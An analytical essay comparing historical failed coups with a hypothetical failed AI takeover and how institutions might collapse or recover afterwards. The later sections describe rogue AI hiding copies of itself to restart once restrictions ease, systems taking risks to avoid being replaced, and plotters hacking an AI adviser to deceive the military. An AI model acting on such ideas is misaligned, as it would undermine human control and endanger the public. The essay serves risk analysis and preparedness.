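Few states have lost as much after a failed coup as the Soviet Union did in the last four months of 1991. But major political change also soon followed at least four earlier failed attempts in the twentieth century. A government fell in Russia in 1917, government by parliamentary parties ended in Japan in 1932, France lost Algeria in 1962, and President Sukarno of Indonesia lost power to a general in 1966. During the Wagner mutiny of 2023, the Russian state looked just as weak for a day, but Vladimir Putin stayed in power.

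Not all of these were coups in the strict sense. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a record of coups worldwide since 1950, count only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites "to unseat the sitting executive." The French generals wanted to reverse a policy, the Indonesian officers said they were protecting their president, and Wagner's leader demanded the dismissal of two officials. Historians still disagree about what the Russian general of 1917 wanted.

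### Kornilov and Kerensky, 1917

The closest parallel to 1991 also comes from Russia. After the tsar fell in early 1917, a Provisional Government ruled alongside the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies that many soldiers in the capital were more willing to obey. In July the new prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, made General Lavr Kornilov commander in chief of an army that was losing the war with Germany. Kornilov wanted to extend the death penalty to civilians and put the railways and arms factories under martial law. Kerensky sympathized with much of this but disliked Kornilov's tone.

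On 7 September (25 August in the calendar Russia then used), Kornilov ordered troops into Petrograd. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Kornilov, Lavr Georgievich* (2014), he also told a former government official that Kerensky, the prime minister, must proclaim martial law, hand all military and civil authority to the commander in chief, and come to army headquarters. Kerensky checked these demands with Kornilov by teleprinter the next day, then denounced him as a traitor.

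The Soviet was mainly responsible for stopping Kornilov. Siegelbaum, in *Kornilov Affair*, credits part of the Petrograd garrison, armed workers organized as Red Guards, and the railroad workers who halted the trains carrying Kornilov's men. Agitators then talked the soldiers out of going further, and there was very little fighting. By 13 September the general leading the advance had shot himself and Kornilov was under arrest.

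The Bolsheviks gained most from the failed coup. Kerensky's government had been prosecuting them since their armed demonstrations in July, but now it needed their help against Kornilov. It released Leon Trotsky and other prisoners, and Bolshevik fighters kept the weapons they had obtained to defend the capital. Kerensky also lost the support of army officers, who resented his treatment of Kornilov and did not come to his aid when the Bolsheviks overthrew him on 7 November, eight weeks after Kornilov's defeat.

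Historians have never agreed that the Kornilov affair was a coup. 1914-1918-online describes three readings, in which Kornilov carefully planned a seizure of power, Kerensky manipulated a simple-minded Kornilov to strengthen himself, or the two men tried to set up a more authoritarian government together and botched it. A former minister, Vladimir Lvov, had passed himself off to Kornilov as Kerensky's emissary, so Kornilov and Kerensky may each have misunderstood what the other was proposing. The historian Harvey Asher concludes that Kornilov may have wanted the government's approval but was prepared to proceed without it. The question may never be settled because, according to Kowalski's *Kornilov affair*, the evidence has gaps and much of what survives is anecdotal or selective.

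The uncertainty hurt Kerensky because the left suspected that he had plotted with Kornilov, while many officers thought he had betrayed Kornilov. Gorbachev faced similar suspicions after Foros, and he too owed his rescue to a body that competed with his government. But Yeltsin already held an elected office and could take over ministries by decree, whereas the Bolsheviks had to carry out a second armed seizure. They might have managed it without the Kornilov affair, since the economy was collapsing, peasants were seizing land and Bolshevik influence was already recovering by August. The affair did give them arms and a reputation as defenders of the revolution when few people would defend the government.

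### The 15 May incident, 1932

From 1924, parties in Japan's parliament, the Diet, formed the country's cabinets for about eight years, according to the National Diet Library. On 15 May 1932 a group of young naval officers, helped by army cadets and civilian ultranationalists, killed the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. They wanted military rule but never came close to controlling the government.

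The National Diet Library's *5.15 Incident of 1932* describes the search for a successor to Prime Minister Inukai. On 19 May the emperor's grand chamberlain told Saionji Kinmochi, the elder statesman who recommended prime ministers, that the emperor wanted a man of good character with no fascist leanings and did not mind whether he led a single-party cabinet or a "cabinet of cooperation." Inukai's party still had a large majority in the Diet, but on 22 May Saionji recommended an admiral, Saitō Makoto, who formed a national unity cabinet made up mainly of bureaucrats, with some party men. Japan did not have another fully party-based cabinet until after the Second World War.

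The plotters therefore lost, but they got part of what they wanted within a week. Party government ended without anyone taking power by force, because Saionji stopped recommending party leaders as prime minister at a time when the army opposed another party cabinet and further assassinations seemed likely.

The KGB and the Soviet army command suffered for their leaders' part in the coup, but in Japan both the assassins and the next prime minister came from the navy. The courts gave the assassins very light sentences, and much of the public sympathized with the men. *Pure Spirits* (Orbach 2018) traces this leniency to a long-standing view in Japanese justice, which Orbach calls subjectivism, that an offender's state of mind matters enormously in judging the offense. A young officer who killed out of sincere devotion to the emperor could expect some understanding. An institution may emerge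 stronger from its members' failed attempt if the public admires their motives.

The incident probably did more to hasten the end of party cabinets than to cause it. The National Diet Library's *Crisis in Constitutional Politics* notes that the cabinet had been unable to check the military since 1931, when the army began acting on its own in Manchuria. The parties later tried to win back support by reforming the Diet, but those efforts suffered when critics attacked the constitutional theory that had justified party cabinets.

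### The Algiers putsch, 1961

France had been fighting the National Liberation Front (FLN), an Algerian independence movement, since 1954. In January 1961 three-quarters of French voters approved self-determination for Algeria. On the night of 21 April, four retired generals, Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud, Raoul Salan and André Zeller, seized Algiers with the help of serving paratroopers to try to force President Charles de Gaulle to keep Algeria French.

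On 23 April, de Gaulle appeared on television in his general's uniform and forbade every French soldier to obey the four generals. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many of them refused to follow officers who sided with the putsch. Commanders who had been waiting to see who would win stayed loyal. The attempt collapsed by 26 April with one soldier dead, and at the end of May a court sentenced Challe and Zeller to fifteen years in prison. Salan and Jouhaud went underground and joined a terrorist organization that fought on for French Algeria.

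The generals had rebelled to keep Algeria French, but formal talks between France and the FLN opened in May 1961, and Algeria became independent in July 1962, a little over fourteen months after the putsch. The failed putsch probably did not cause this, because de Gaulle had already decided to let Algerians choose their future. But it did remove the officers best placed to obstruct a settlement, and de Gaulle dissolved the parachute regiment that had led the seizure.

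The putsch affected de Gaulle quite differently from the way August 1991 affected Gorbachev. De Gaulle gave the order that defeated the generals, in public and in his own name, and soldiers obeyed it. No rival in Paris could claim the credit. France lost territory, but its president and constitution came through stronger. De Gaulle had already been preparing to give up that territory, whereas Gorbachev had been trying to keep nine republics in the union.

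### Indonesia, 1965

In the early hours of 1 October 1965, soldiers calling themselves the 30 September Movement kidnapped and killed six of the Indonesian army's most senior generals in Jakarta. A seventh, the defense minister, escaped, but the soldiers fatally shot his five-year-old daughter. At seven that morning Lieutenant Colonel Untung, a commander in the presidential guard, announced on the radio that the movement had acted to prevent a coup against President Sukarno, which he said a CIA-backed "Council of Generals" had planned for 5 October.

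Major General Suharto, the head of the army's strategic reserve, took charge of the surviving command and defeated the movement in Jakarta within about a day. He blamed the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI). Over the following months the army and civilian militias killed people they took for Communists, half a million or more by most estimates.

Sukarno had stayed in power by balancing the army against the PKI, so the party's destruction left him dependent on Suharto. On 11 March 1966 Sukarno signed an order that let Suharto take whatever measures he thought necessary to restore security. Two differing versions of the document exist. Suharto used the order to ban the PKI the next day. He became acting president in March 1967 and president a year later, and ruled until 1998.

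Whether the 30 September Movement was a coup attempt depends on its real target. It attacked generals and claimed to be defending President Sukarno, so it hardly qualifies under Powell and Thyne's definition. On another view, the plotters meant to seize control through Sukarno or replace him later. It is also unclear who was behind the movement. The army blamed the whole PKI, but others blame only the party's leader, D. N. Aidit, and a small secret bureau around him. Still others see mainly a quarrel within the army, and some suspect that Suharto knew of the plan beforehand. Under any of these interpretations, most of the people killed afterwards are unlikely to have known anything about it.

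Sukarno survived an attempted seizure of power that may not have been directed against him, then lost power to Suharto, who had defeated it. Unlike Yeltsin, Suharto was formally subordinate to the president he replaced. A rival authority can therefore form inside a government, under someone the president relies on for protection.

### The Wagner mutiny, 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin ran the Wagner Group, a private army that the Russian state had paid to fight in Ukraine and elsewhere. For about six months he quarreled in public with the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, who were trying to bring his men under their control. On 23 June 2023 he rebelled and demanded the removal of both officials. His fighters took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance and sent a column toward Moscow.

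For a day the government looked helpless. Wagner shot down a command aircraft and at least one helicopter, killing thirteen or more servicemen. Few troops on the ground tried to stop the column, but almost no regular soldiers joined it. After about twenty-three hours Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus and turned his men around. Two months later he died in a plane crash, which many people believe was an assassination. Shoigu and Gerasimov kept their posts, and Putin won another term in March 2024.

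The soldiers' passivity should have lowered anyone's estimate of the state's strength, as in the earlier belief-updating example. But unlike in August 1991, hardly anyone could act on the new estimate. A governor or general who decided on 24 June that Putin was weak had nobody to defect to. Prigozhin led no government or parliament and said he was not trying to overthrow the president. Navalny, the opposition's best-known figure, was in prison.

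The other conditions of 1991 were missing too. The heads of the army, the security service and the National Guard sided with Putin, at least in public, so he did not need to dismantle the institutions that protected him. Within days, the National Guard's commander announced that it would receive tanks. The mutiny discredited only one armed organization, Wagner, and the state broke it up and absorbed much of it.

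No part of Russia tried to leave either. Its republics still had their own leaders, but these men owed their positions to the Kremlin. Chechnya had declared independence after the 1991 coup, but its ruler in 2023, Ramzan Kadyrov, sent fighters against Wagner.

The mutiny may have failed to do lasting damage partly for simpler reasons. It was over in a day, it ended in a bargain before anyone tested whether troops would defend Moscow, and Russia was at war. If the column had reached the capital, Putin's position might have looked very different.

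### The four conditions compared

The table covers the five other cases and August 1991. The entries are judgments, and several could reasonably go the other way.

| Attempt | Attackers from inside the enforcing bodies | Rival authority ready to take over | Institutions disabled by their part in it | Members able to leave | What ended, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornilov, 1917 | yes, the commander in chief | yes, the Petrograd Soviet | partly, the officer corps | partly, Finland and Ukraine | Provisional Government, eight weeks |
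| Japan, 1932 | yes, but junior officers | partly, the armed services | no, the navy gained | no | party cabinets, one week |
| Algiers, 1961 | yes, retired generals and serving paratroopers | in Algeria, the FLN; in France, none | only a few regiments | yes, Algeria | French Algeria, fourteen months |
| Indonesia, 1965 | yes, guard and army officers | yes, the army under Suharto | yes, the PKI, on disputed evidence | no | Sukarno's power, five months |
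| Soviet Union, 1991 | yes, the heads of the army, KGB and police | yes, Russia under Yeltsin | yes, almost all of them | yes, the republics | the Union, four months |
| Wagner, 2023 | partly, a private army paid by the state | no | only Wagner | no | nothing |

Every row, including Wagner's, has attackers from inside the enforcing bodies, as expected in a list of coups and mutinies. Their rank varies, though, and may matter more than their presence. The 1991 coup is the only case in which the heads of all the main armed services took part. When junior officers or a private army rebel, a government still has commanders to send against them.

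The lack of a rival authority best separates the Wagner mutiny from the other cases. But a rival authority is also the condition easiest to read into the past with hindsight. Few people in September 1965 would have named Suharto as the alternative to Sukarno, and the Japanese armed services in 1932 were divided, with no single leader waiting to govern. Yeltsin and the Petrograd Soviet are firmer examples, because people were already choosing between them and the government before anyone attacked it.

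Implicated institutions lost heavily in 1965 and 1991, but the Japanese navy did not, because the outcome depended on who judged them. In Indonesia, Suharto decided what the PKI was guilty of. In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the republics' leaders all had reasons to weaken the KGB. The Japanese navy faced lenient judges and a sympathetic public.

Having members able to leave affected only whether a state lost territory. Algeria had an independence movement with its own army and provisional government, and the Soviet republics had parliaments and borders. In 1917 Finland and Ukraine were seeking autonomy before Kornilov's attempt, but they declared independence only after the Bolsheviks had taken power, so his defeat affected them indirectly. Japan and Indonesia kept their territory, but the way they were governed changed.

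August 1991 is the only case in which all four conditions were clearly present, and the only one in which a leader, a system of rule and a state all fell within months. The Kornilov affair is the closest to it. There are too few cases to tell whether all four conditions were needed to cause such a collapse or whether one or two would have been enough.

### Cases chosen for their outcome

The table includes the first four attempts because something ended after them, and the Wagner mutiny as a case where nothing did. These cases help show how a failed attempt can bring down an order, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often that happens. A list chosen to make the opposite point could include the failed coups in Spain in 1981, after which democracy grew stronger, and in Turkey in 2016, after which the president's position grew stronger.

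Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing order fell after 9 of 100 failed coups, and that a rival authority was present in all 9 of those cases and in 30 of the 91 where the order survived. Someone who studied only the collapses would find a rival authority every time, but the order survived in 30 of the 39 cases with a rival, or about three in four. A rival's presence would still be informative, because in this example no order fell without one, but it would be a poor basis for predicting collapse.

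Between 1950 and 2015, about half of coup attempts against dictatorships failed during the Cold War, and 63 percent failed after it. Democracy followed 6 percent of the failed attempts and a new dictatorship followed 3 percent, so about nine in ten of these regimes survived. Successful coups changed the regime in 68 percent of cases before 1990 and 90 percent afterwards. These figures exclude attempts against democracies, such as the 1961 attempt in France. They also record changes of regime but not losses of territory, so they cannot show how often a country breaks up after a failed coup.

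An earlier statistical analysis by Thyne and Powell found that failed coups roughly doubled a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy over the next three years. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) undermined this result in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* by re-examining the thirteen transitions behind it. Six had also followed a recent successful coup, and in five more the ruler had been forced out in some other way, such as assassination or mass protest. Only the transitions in Zambia and Madagascar had followed a failed coup without either of these complications.

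In Zambia, crowds filled the streets of the capital on 30 June 1990 to celebrate the overthrow of President Kenneth Kaunda, then learned that he was still in office. He lost a multiparty election the following year. Kaunda must have learned a good deal about his popularity from the celebrations, but much of this was already clear from riots over food prices in the preceding days, when the security forces killed nearly thirty people. In Madagascar, the president had begun the transition before the attempt, and later reports suggested that the attackers had not come from the state.

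Powell and colleagues conclude that a failed coup usually pushes a country further along the path it was already on. Plotters often act to stop something the government is doing. When they fail, they have exposed themselves and given the ruler a pretext to remove them, along with opponents who had no part in the plot. A reformer can then reform faster, and a dictator can take more power. After a failed coup in Libya in 1975, for example, Muammar Gaddafi cut the ruling council from twelve members to five, and two years later he abolished it.

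Easton and Siverson's *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (2018) found that authoritarian leaders who purged more severely after surviving a coup went on to rule for longer. Democratic leaders gained no such advantage. This does not prove that purges keep rulers in power, since rulers who are already secure can purge more harshly. Still, the pattern helps to explain why Gorbachev lost power. The purge after August 1991 was severe, but Yeltsin directed much of it. Similarly, Suharto ran the purge in Indonesia and Sukarno lost power, whereas de Gaulle and Putin dealt with their own rebels and stayed in office.

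The idea of a failed veto also fits two of the cases closely. The French generals tried to stop Algeria from leaving, and the Emergency Committee tried to stop a treaty that moved power to the republics. Both governments were already giving up control of territory, and they gave up the rest after the attempts failed. De Gaulle had been heading for roughly that outcome in Algeria, but Gorbachev had been heading for a looser Union with himself as president, and the coup's failure led to the Union's breakup instead. Indonesia does not fit the pattern, because the PKI had been gaining influence at the army's expense until the attempt, and the army destroyed the party within months.

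## Whether a failed AI takeover could break institutions in the same way

The Emergency Committee's defeat did the Union more harm than anything the committee did during its three days in charge. AI systems that tried to seize power and lost might do similar harm. In a failed AI takeover, AI systems try to take lasting control from humans and people stop them, however much damage the systems do first. The Soviet case suggests that a government could survive such an attempt and still collapse in the following months.

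This is an argument from analogy, not a forecast. Nobody has had to recover from a failed AI takeover, and the AI security incidents of 2026 fell far short of one. There is also little research to draw on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that AI safety work has focused almost entirely on prevention and very little on systems that have already escaped.

Whether a failed AI takeover could break institutions depends heavily on the size of the attempt. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research rated twelve scenarios from the literature by how many people an event harms and how badly, and by how hard it is to stop. They distinguish "deviation," which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and can be contained only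 with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. A failed takeover serious enough to compare with August 1991 would be bounded. If engineers caught the system on one company's servers and deleted it that afternoon, it would be a deviation and would change few minds outside the company.

### AI systems inside the bodies they attack

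The men who attacked Gorbachev ran the army, the KGB and the police. An AI takeover would resemble their coup only if AI systems were already doing much of the work of an army, a ministry or a company that develops AI. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring AI into defense and sensitive government work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to seize a state, predicts that competition will push armies and AI developers to automate, and that governments may follow to save money or to get more loyal staff.

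Any claim about what people would conclude after such systems had rebelled and lost is an inference from 1991. As with human enforcers, their conclusion would depend on which side the systems had been on. A government whose AI systems stopped a criminal group's rogue program would probably look stronger. But a government would look weaker, even after a complete victory, if the program that rebelled had run its payments and guarded its networks.

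The loss of trust could go further than it did in Moscow. After the coup, individual Soviet officers could say they had resisted, and some had. Thousands of copies of one AI model have the same internal settings, so a hidden goal in one copy is a reason to suspect them all. Forethought makes the related point that a whole AI workforce could descend from just a few compromised systems. A government that had bought its systems from several unrelated developers could at least keep using the other developers' systems.

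### Who would take over

Yeltsin's government was ready to give orders when Gorbachev's ministers went to jail. After a failed AI takeover, authority could pass to a security agency, an AI company, a foreign state or another AI system. The sources show that some of these could be in a strong position, but no source describes how authority would pass to them.

The best evidence on companies comes from *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. It describes four two-hour exercises in which different groups played the American president's senior security advisers. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's networks, with no known motive. Many players noted that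 the people who understand AI well enough to respond work mostly in private companies, and that the government would also need information from whoever owned the affected networks. A company that supplied the expertise and the information and stopped the attack would earn much of the credit. But it would have no voters or courts behind it, so it would resemble Suharto, who defended a president while making him dependent, more than Yeltsin.

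A security agency would have a more obvious claim to control the AI companies after a failed takeover. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a possible American national project in which the government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They list authoritarian power grabs among its risks. They do not present the project as the result of a failed takeover, but one could provide the reason for it. Forethought warns that a single centralized project would make coups easier, and that leaders face less scrutiny in a crisis. An agency that took over the AI companies to prevent another AI takeover attempt could therefore give the people running it the means to seize power.

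Another AI system might get the credit. One proposal for fighting a rogue AI is a "hunter/killer" AI that would spread through the same networks and delete it. In another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) doubts that such a system could be both strong enough to win and constrained enough to stay under human control. If it won, it would be running on the machines it had cleared, and officials would have to decide whether to trust it. A foreign state whose own systems had escaped the attack could offer replacements on its own terms, though this last possibility is pure inference.

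### When the defenders need the suspect systems

Soviet institutions lost their powers after the coup because their leaders had joined or tolerated it. A failed AI takeover could also disable an institution in a more mechanical way, because officials might have to switch off the AI systems it needs to function.

RAND's players wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out. Gruetzemacher describes how people could become so dependent on AI that they lost the skills to manage without it. He treats this as a slow, accidental way of losing control, but the same dependence would also make it hard to recover from a deliberate takeover attempt. For example, a tax office that had let its human experts go could not bring them back immediately.

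After a failed AI takeover, government investigators would have a similar problem if the engineers who understood the model worked for the company that built it. They would have to rely on a suspect to explain the crime. They might also need AI tools to read the evidence, and those tools could come from the same company.

But switching off an AI system is easier to reverse than abolishing an institution. A ministry could return to an older model or buy a different one, and work might resume within weeks. Nobody could restore the Communist Party's authority so easily. The damage to institutions would depend mainly on whether a trusted substitute existed, and officials can work to have one ready in advance.

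### Countries and firms that could leave

The republics could leave the Union because they already had borders, parliaments and leaders. Countries and companies can also leave treaties, shared computing services and voluntary safety commitments. None of this report's sources predicts that they would leave after a failed AI takeover, but several describe strains that would give them reasons to.

A failed AI takeover could strain relations between governments if they disagreed over who was responsible. RAND's players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and allied governments that drew different conclusions from the same evidence would presumably disagree in the same way. Stopping the AI could also strain relations because, as Gruetzemacher observes, one country cannot stop a system spread across borders unless it gets other countries'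 cooperation or violates their sovereignty. A country that lost electricity or internet access because of a neighbor's emergency measures might well decide to build its own networks.

Barnett and Scher also discuss a world in which states hold back each other's AI programs by threatening to sabotage them. They think this would be stable only if each state could see clearly what the others were doing. A failed takeover could make that impossible, since governments would hide whatever they had left, and other states would struggle to tell a shutdown from a secret restart.

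This is the weakest part of the analogy. Ukraine could govern itself the day after it left the Soviet Union, but a country that depends on foreign chips and models would have much less of its own to rely on after leaving an AI agreement. Leaving such an agreement also would not change any borders, so a failed takeover would be more likely to break up an alliance or a market than a state.

### The damage done by stopping it

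Stopping the Emergency Committee left almost nothing to repair, but to stop an AI system, people might have to shut down things they need themselves. Gruetzemacher's framework is mostly about how to limit the harm from such a shutdown.

He begins with the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible." Governments can do nothing about the impossible cases once they happen, so he wants them to work in advance on making those cases merely costly. He divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which a system intentionally resists human control, and accidental ones, such as a group of AI systems that react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. Only the adversarial cases are comparable to a coup.

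An AI system needs data centers, networks, power, factories and robots to operate worldwide, and containing it means cutting off some of these. Gruetzemacher sorts the containment measures into three classes by how disruptive they are.

| Class | What officials restrict | Measures against an AI system that resists | Measures against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most a single data center | closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them | automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a human must approve |
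| 1 | important parts of critical infrastructure | dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a joint international response | emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | critical infrastructure on a wide scale | shutting down power and production | shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders |

For accidents he favors automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system resists, people would move up the classes step by step, with increasingly senior officials authorizing each step, and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Class 2 would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he reserves it for when humans are about to lose control altogether.

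Even Class 0 can do a lot of damage. His example is an AI agent in one data center that writes malicious software exploiting many unknown security flaws and spreads it before its operators notice and shut the agent down. No one has to cut off a network or a power station, but the economy, digital systems and institutions may all be harmed.

Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a class when the damage from an incident exceeds roughly the damage that the stronger measures would do. Taken literally, this would make officials wait until the incident had done as much harm as a shutdown would, and then order the shutdown, roughly doubling the total harm. It would make more sense to compare the harm from the shutdown with the harm still to come from the incident, as he in effect does for Class 2. But future harm is very hard to estimate in the middle of an attack. He wants extremely high confidence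 before anyone orders Class 2, and concedes that such confidence may not come quickly.

Containment also does not end the threat. A system might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, with a small program that watched the news and restarted it once the restrictions eased. It would come back knowing why its first attempt had failed. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate stage, threat neutralization, between containment and recovery. The longer neutralization takes, the more the shutdown costs. The surest method would be to leave the restrictions in place or replace all the equipment, though he doubts people would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential.

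Gruetzemacher judges a recovery by whether government continues and people can still change course later, as well as by the speed of repairs. A recovery that restored electricity but concentrated power in a few hands would be inadequate. The Soviet recovery was quick but went badly by that standard. Gruetzemacher is skeptical of existing plans for keeping governments running through a disaster on this scale. His framework doesn't cover how to detect an escaped system or how to coordinate between countries, and he calls the boundaries between its classes grey. It is best read as a list of decisions that somebody would have to make, with rough costs.

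### What it would take to stop a rogue AI everywhere

Vermeer's RAND study examines the most extreme responses. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human well-being and the American government. He then considers three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics below. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and large computing centers perhaps weaken it most, so the power grid might fail while the computers survived. The detonations would look like a first strike to other nuclear states, which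 might retaliate. Vermeer adds that the attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting, which nobody could know beforehand.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical harm, but it would interrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and military communications, and it might not work.

- Authorities could attack the protocol that routes traffic between networks. They would need to control nearly all the largest network operators at once, and most of these are probably outside the United States.
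- They could disable the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these, nine of them American. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could simply use the numbers.
- They could disconnect the physical exchange points and undersea cables. Shutting the ten or twenty busiest exchanges and some key cables would disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would remain.

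Each method would at best contain the AI. People would then have to organize its removal without the internet.

His third option is to use AI against the rogue AI, either the hunter/killer or "digital vermin," programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue system needed. These would damage less infrastructure, and defenders could give them whole data centers while the rogue system scavenged for machines. But they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. A built-in off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

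Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread, which makes prevention more important, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. He calls the study preliminary. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centers, which would probably do less damage and which he thinks would be better where the targets are known. The damage he describes therefore applies to the worst cases, and most failed takeovers would presumably end before anyone considered the measures he studies.

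The effect on institutions would depend mainly on who got the blame. In 1991 people could see that the plotters had sent the tanks. After a shutdown, a family without power or medicine would be suffering because its own government had acted on secret evidence against an enemy most people had never seen. If the attack turned out to have been smaller than officials thought, the officials who stopped it could lose more authority than if they had done nothing. This is an inference from the scale of the damage that both authors say a shutdown would cause.

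### A defeat that makes institutions stronger

De Gaulle had more authority after the Algiers putsch than before it, and a government whose own orders stopped an AI takeover might gain authority too. Shocks do change what governments do. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) notes that George W. Bush's administration had planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks reversed its plans.

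Gruetzemacher argues that preparation could also deter AI systems. If factories, food supplies and hospitals can survive an emergency shutdown, officials are more likely to order one, and a system considering a takeover has to take that into account. Secure off switches and hardware that needs regular human authorization would make a takeover even harder to plan. A defeated attempt would add to the deterrent by showing that people would use such measures.

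He also says that deterrence may fail against a system that knows its developers will soon replace it. Such a system may take significant risks, because it loses its chance by waiting. Kryuchkov and his colleagues were in much the same position once they knew about the planned dismissals. Developers replace AI models routinely, so this situation could be common if some of those models had goals of their own.

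There is another reason to doubt that institutions would learn the right lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI companies with aviation regulators and with NASA, which traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire to its probable causes and changed the capsule's design. It argues that AI developers cannot do this because they do not understand their models in that detail. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behavior becomes rare. An institution that cannot explain a failure will find it hard to persuade anyone that it has fixed the problem.

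### A defeat that changes little, or speeds up the race

A failed takeover might also be a warning that nobody acts on. Tan (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model of the AI race first posted in December 2025. In the model, two rivals compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The winner gains a decisive advantage, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally.

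A simplified version shows how the argument works. Suppose that deploying costs I and leads to catastrophe with probability p, that a catastrophe costs each side D, and that otherwise the winner gets V and the loser gets S. A side that deploys first can expect (1 − p)V − pD − I. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect (1 − p)S − pD. The advantage of going first is the difference between them:

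(1 − p)(V − S) − I

The damage from a catastrophe, D, cancels out of the comparison. With p at 0.2, V at 100, S at 0, I at 10 and D at 1,000, going first is worth −130 and waiting is worth −200. If D rises to 10,000, the values are −1,930 and −2,000. Both sides expect a loss in either case, but each still does better by 70 if it goes first. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region," and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe becomes more damaging. A warning shot that persuades everyone that AI is more dangerous than they had thought therefore does not stop the race. In the simplified version, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 only reduces the advantage of going first from 70 to 40.

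The result depends on the assumption that one side's restraint does not reduce the danger, because its rival will deploy just as recklessly. Suppose instead that waiting by one side gave the other time for more tests and cut the probability of catastrophe to 0.1. With D at 1,000, waiting would then be worth −100 and going first −130, so waiting would be better, and more so with a larger D. Tan also reports a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can stably hold back if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes rivals who have not yet started racing, while his describes a race already under way.

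If a failed takeover forced both sides to shut down their data centers, they would be closer to the start of the race, when restraint is easier to agree on. If it damaged only one side, the other would have a lead and a strong reason to use it. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's gains. Either might be easier to enact after people had seen what a takeover attempt could do.

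Yudkowsky and Soares give more practical reasons to expect little change. They think a superintelligent system would not fail, so any AI that caused a limited disaster would be much weaker. Companies could then say that the answer was smarter AI or faster work on defenses. They point out that dangerous research on making viruses deadlier continued largely unrestricted after COVID, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause. They accept that a disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if politicians who already wanted a ban were ready to use the disaster, much as officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks. Powell and colleagues found that failed coups tend to work in the same way.

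### Soldiers who can refuse

All these possibilities assume that somebody stops the attempt. In 1991 the plotters needed thousands of people to carry out their orders and could not count on all of them.

Forethought argues that this dependence on people has been one of the main checks on power throughout history, and that AI could remove it. Robots and drones that replaced soldiers could obey one person without hesitation. AI workers could replace officials who resigned or went on strike. Plotters would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest from intervening.

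The change would also affect how officers judge who is winning. The officers Singh studied in Ghana wanted to know what all the other officers would do. Copies of one AI model have no need to guess, since they will mostly do the same thing. If human officers remained but all relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could persuade them that the outcome was settled. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the adviser so that it simultaneously tells the entire military that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Kryuchkov had only television to create that impression, and it failed to do so on the first evening.

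Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power. Applying its argument to AI systems acting on their own requires some inference, but not much, because a system that controlled an automated army would not need soldiers' consent either. Forethought also notes that if people carried out a coup with AI that secretly had other goals, the coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself.

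Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. It also recommends dividing control of military systems among many people, buying those systems from several developers, and fitting autonomous weapons with off switches that do not depend on the AI's judgment. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But the Committee presented its orders as legal, so on the morning of 19 August Soviet officers faced authorities who disagreed about what the law allowed. Forethought admits that it is unclear what an AI system should do in that situation.

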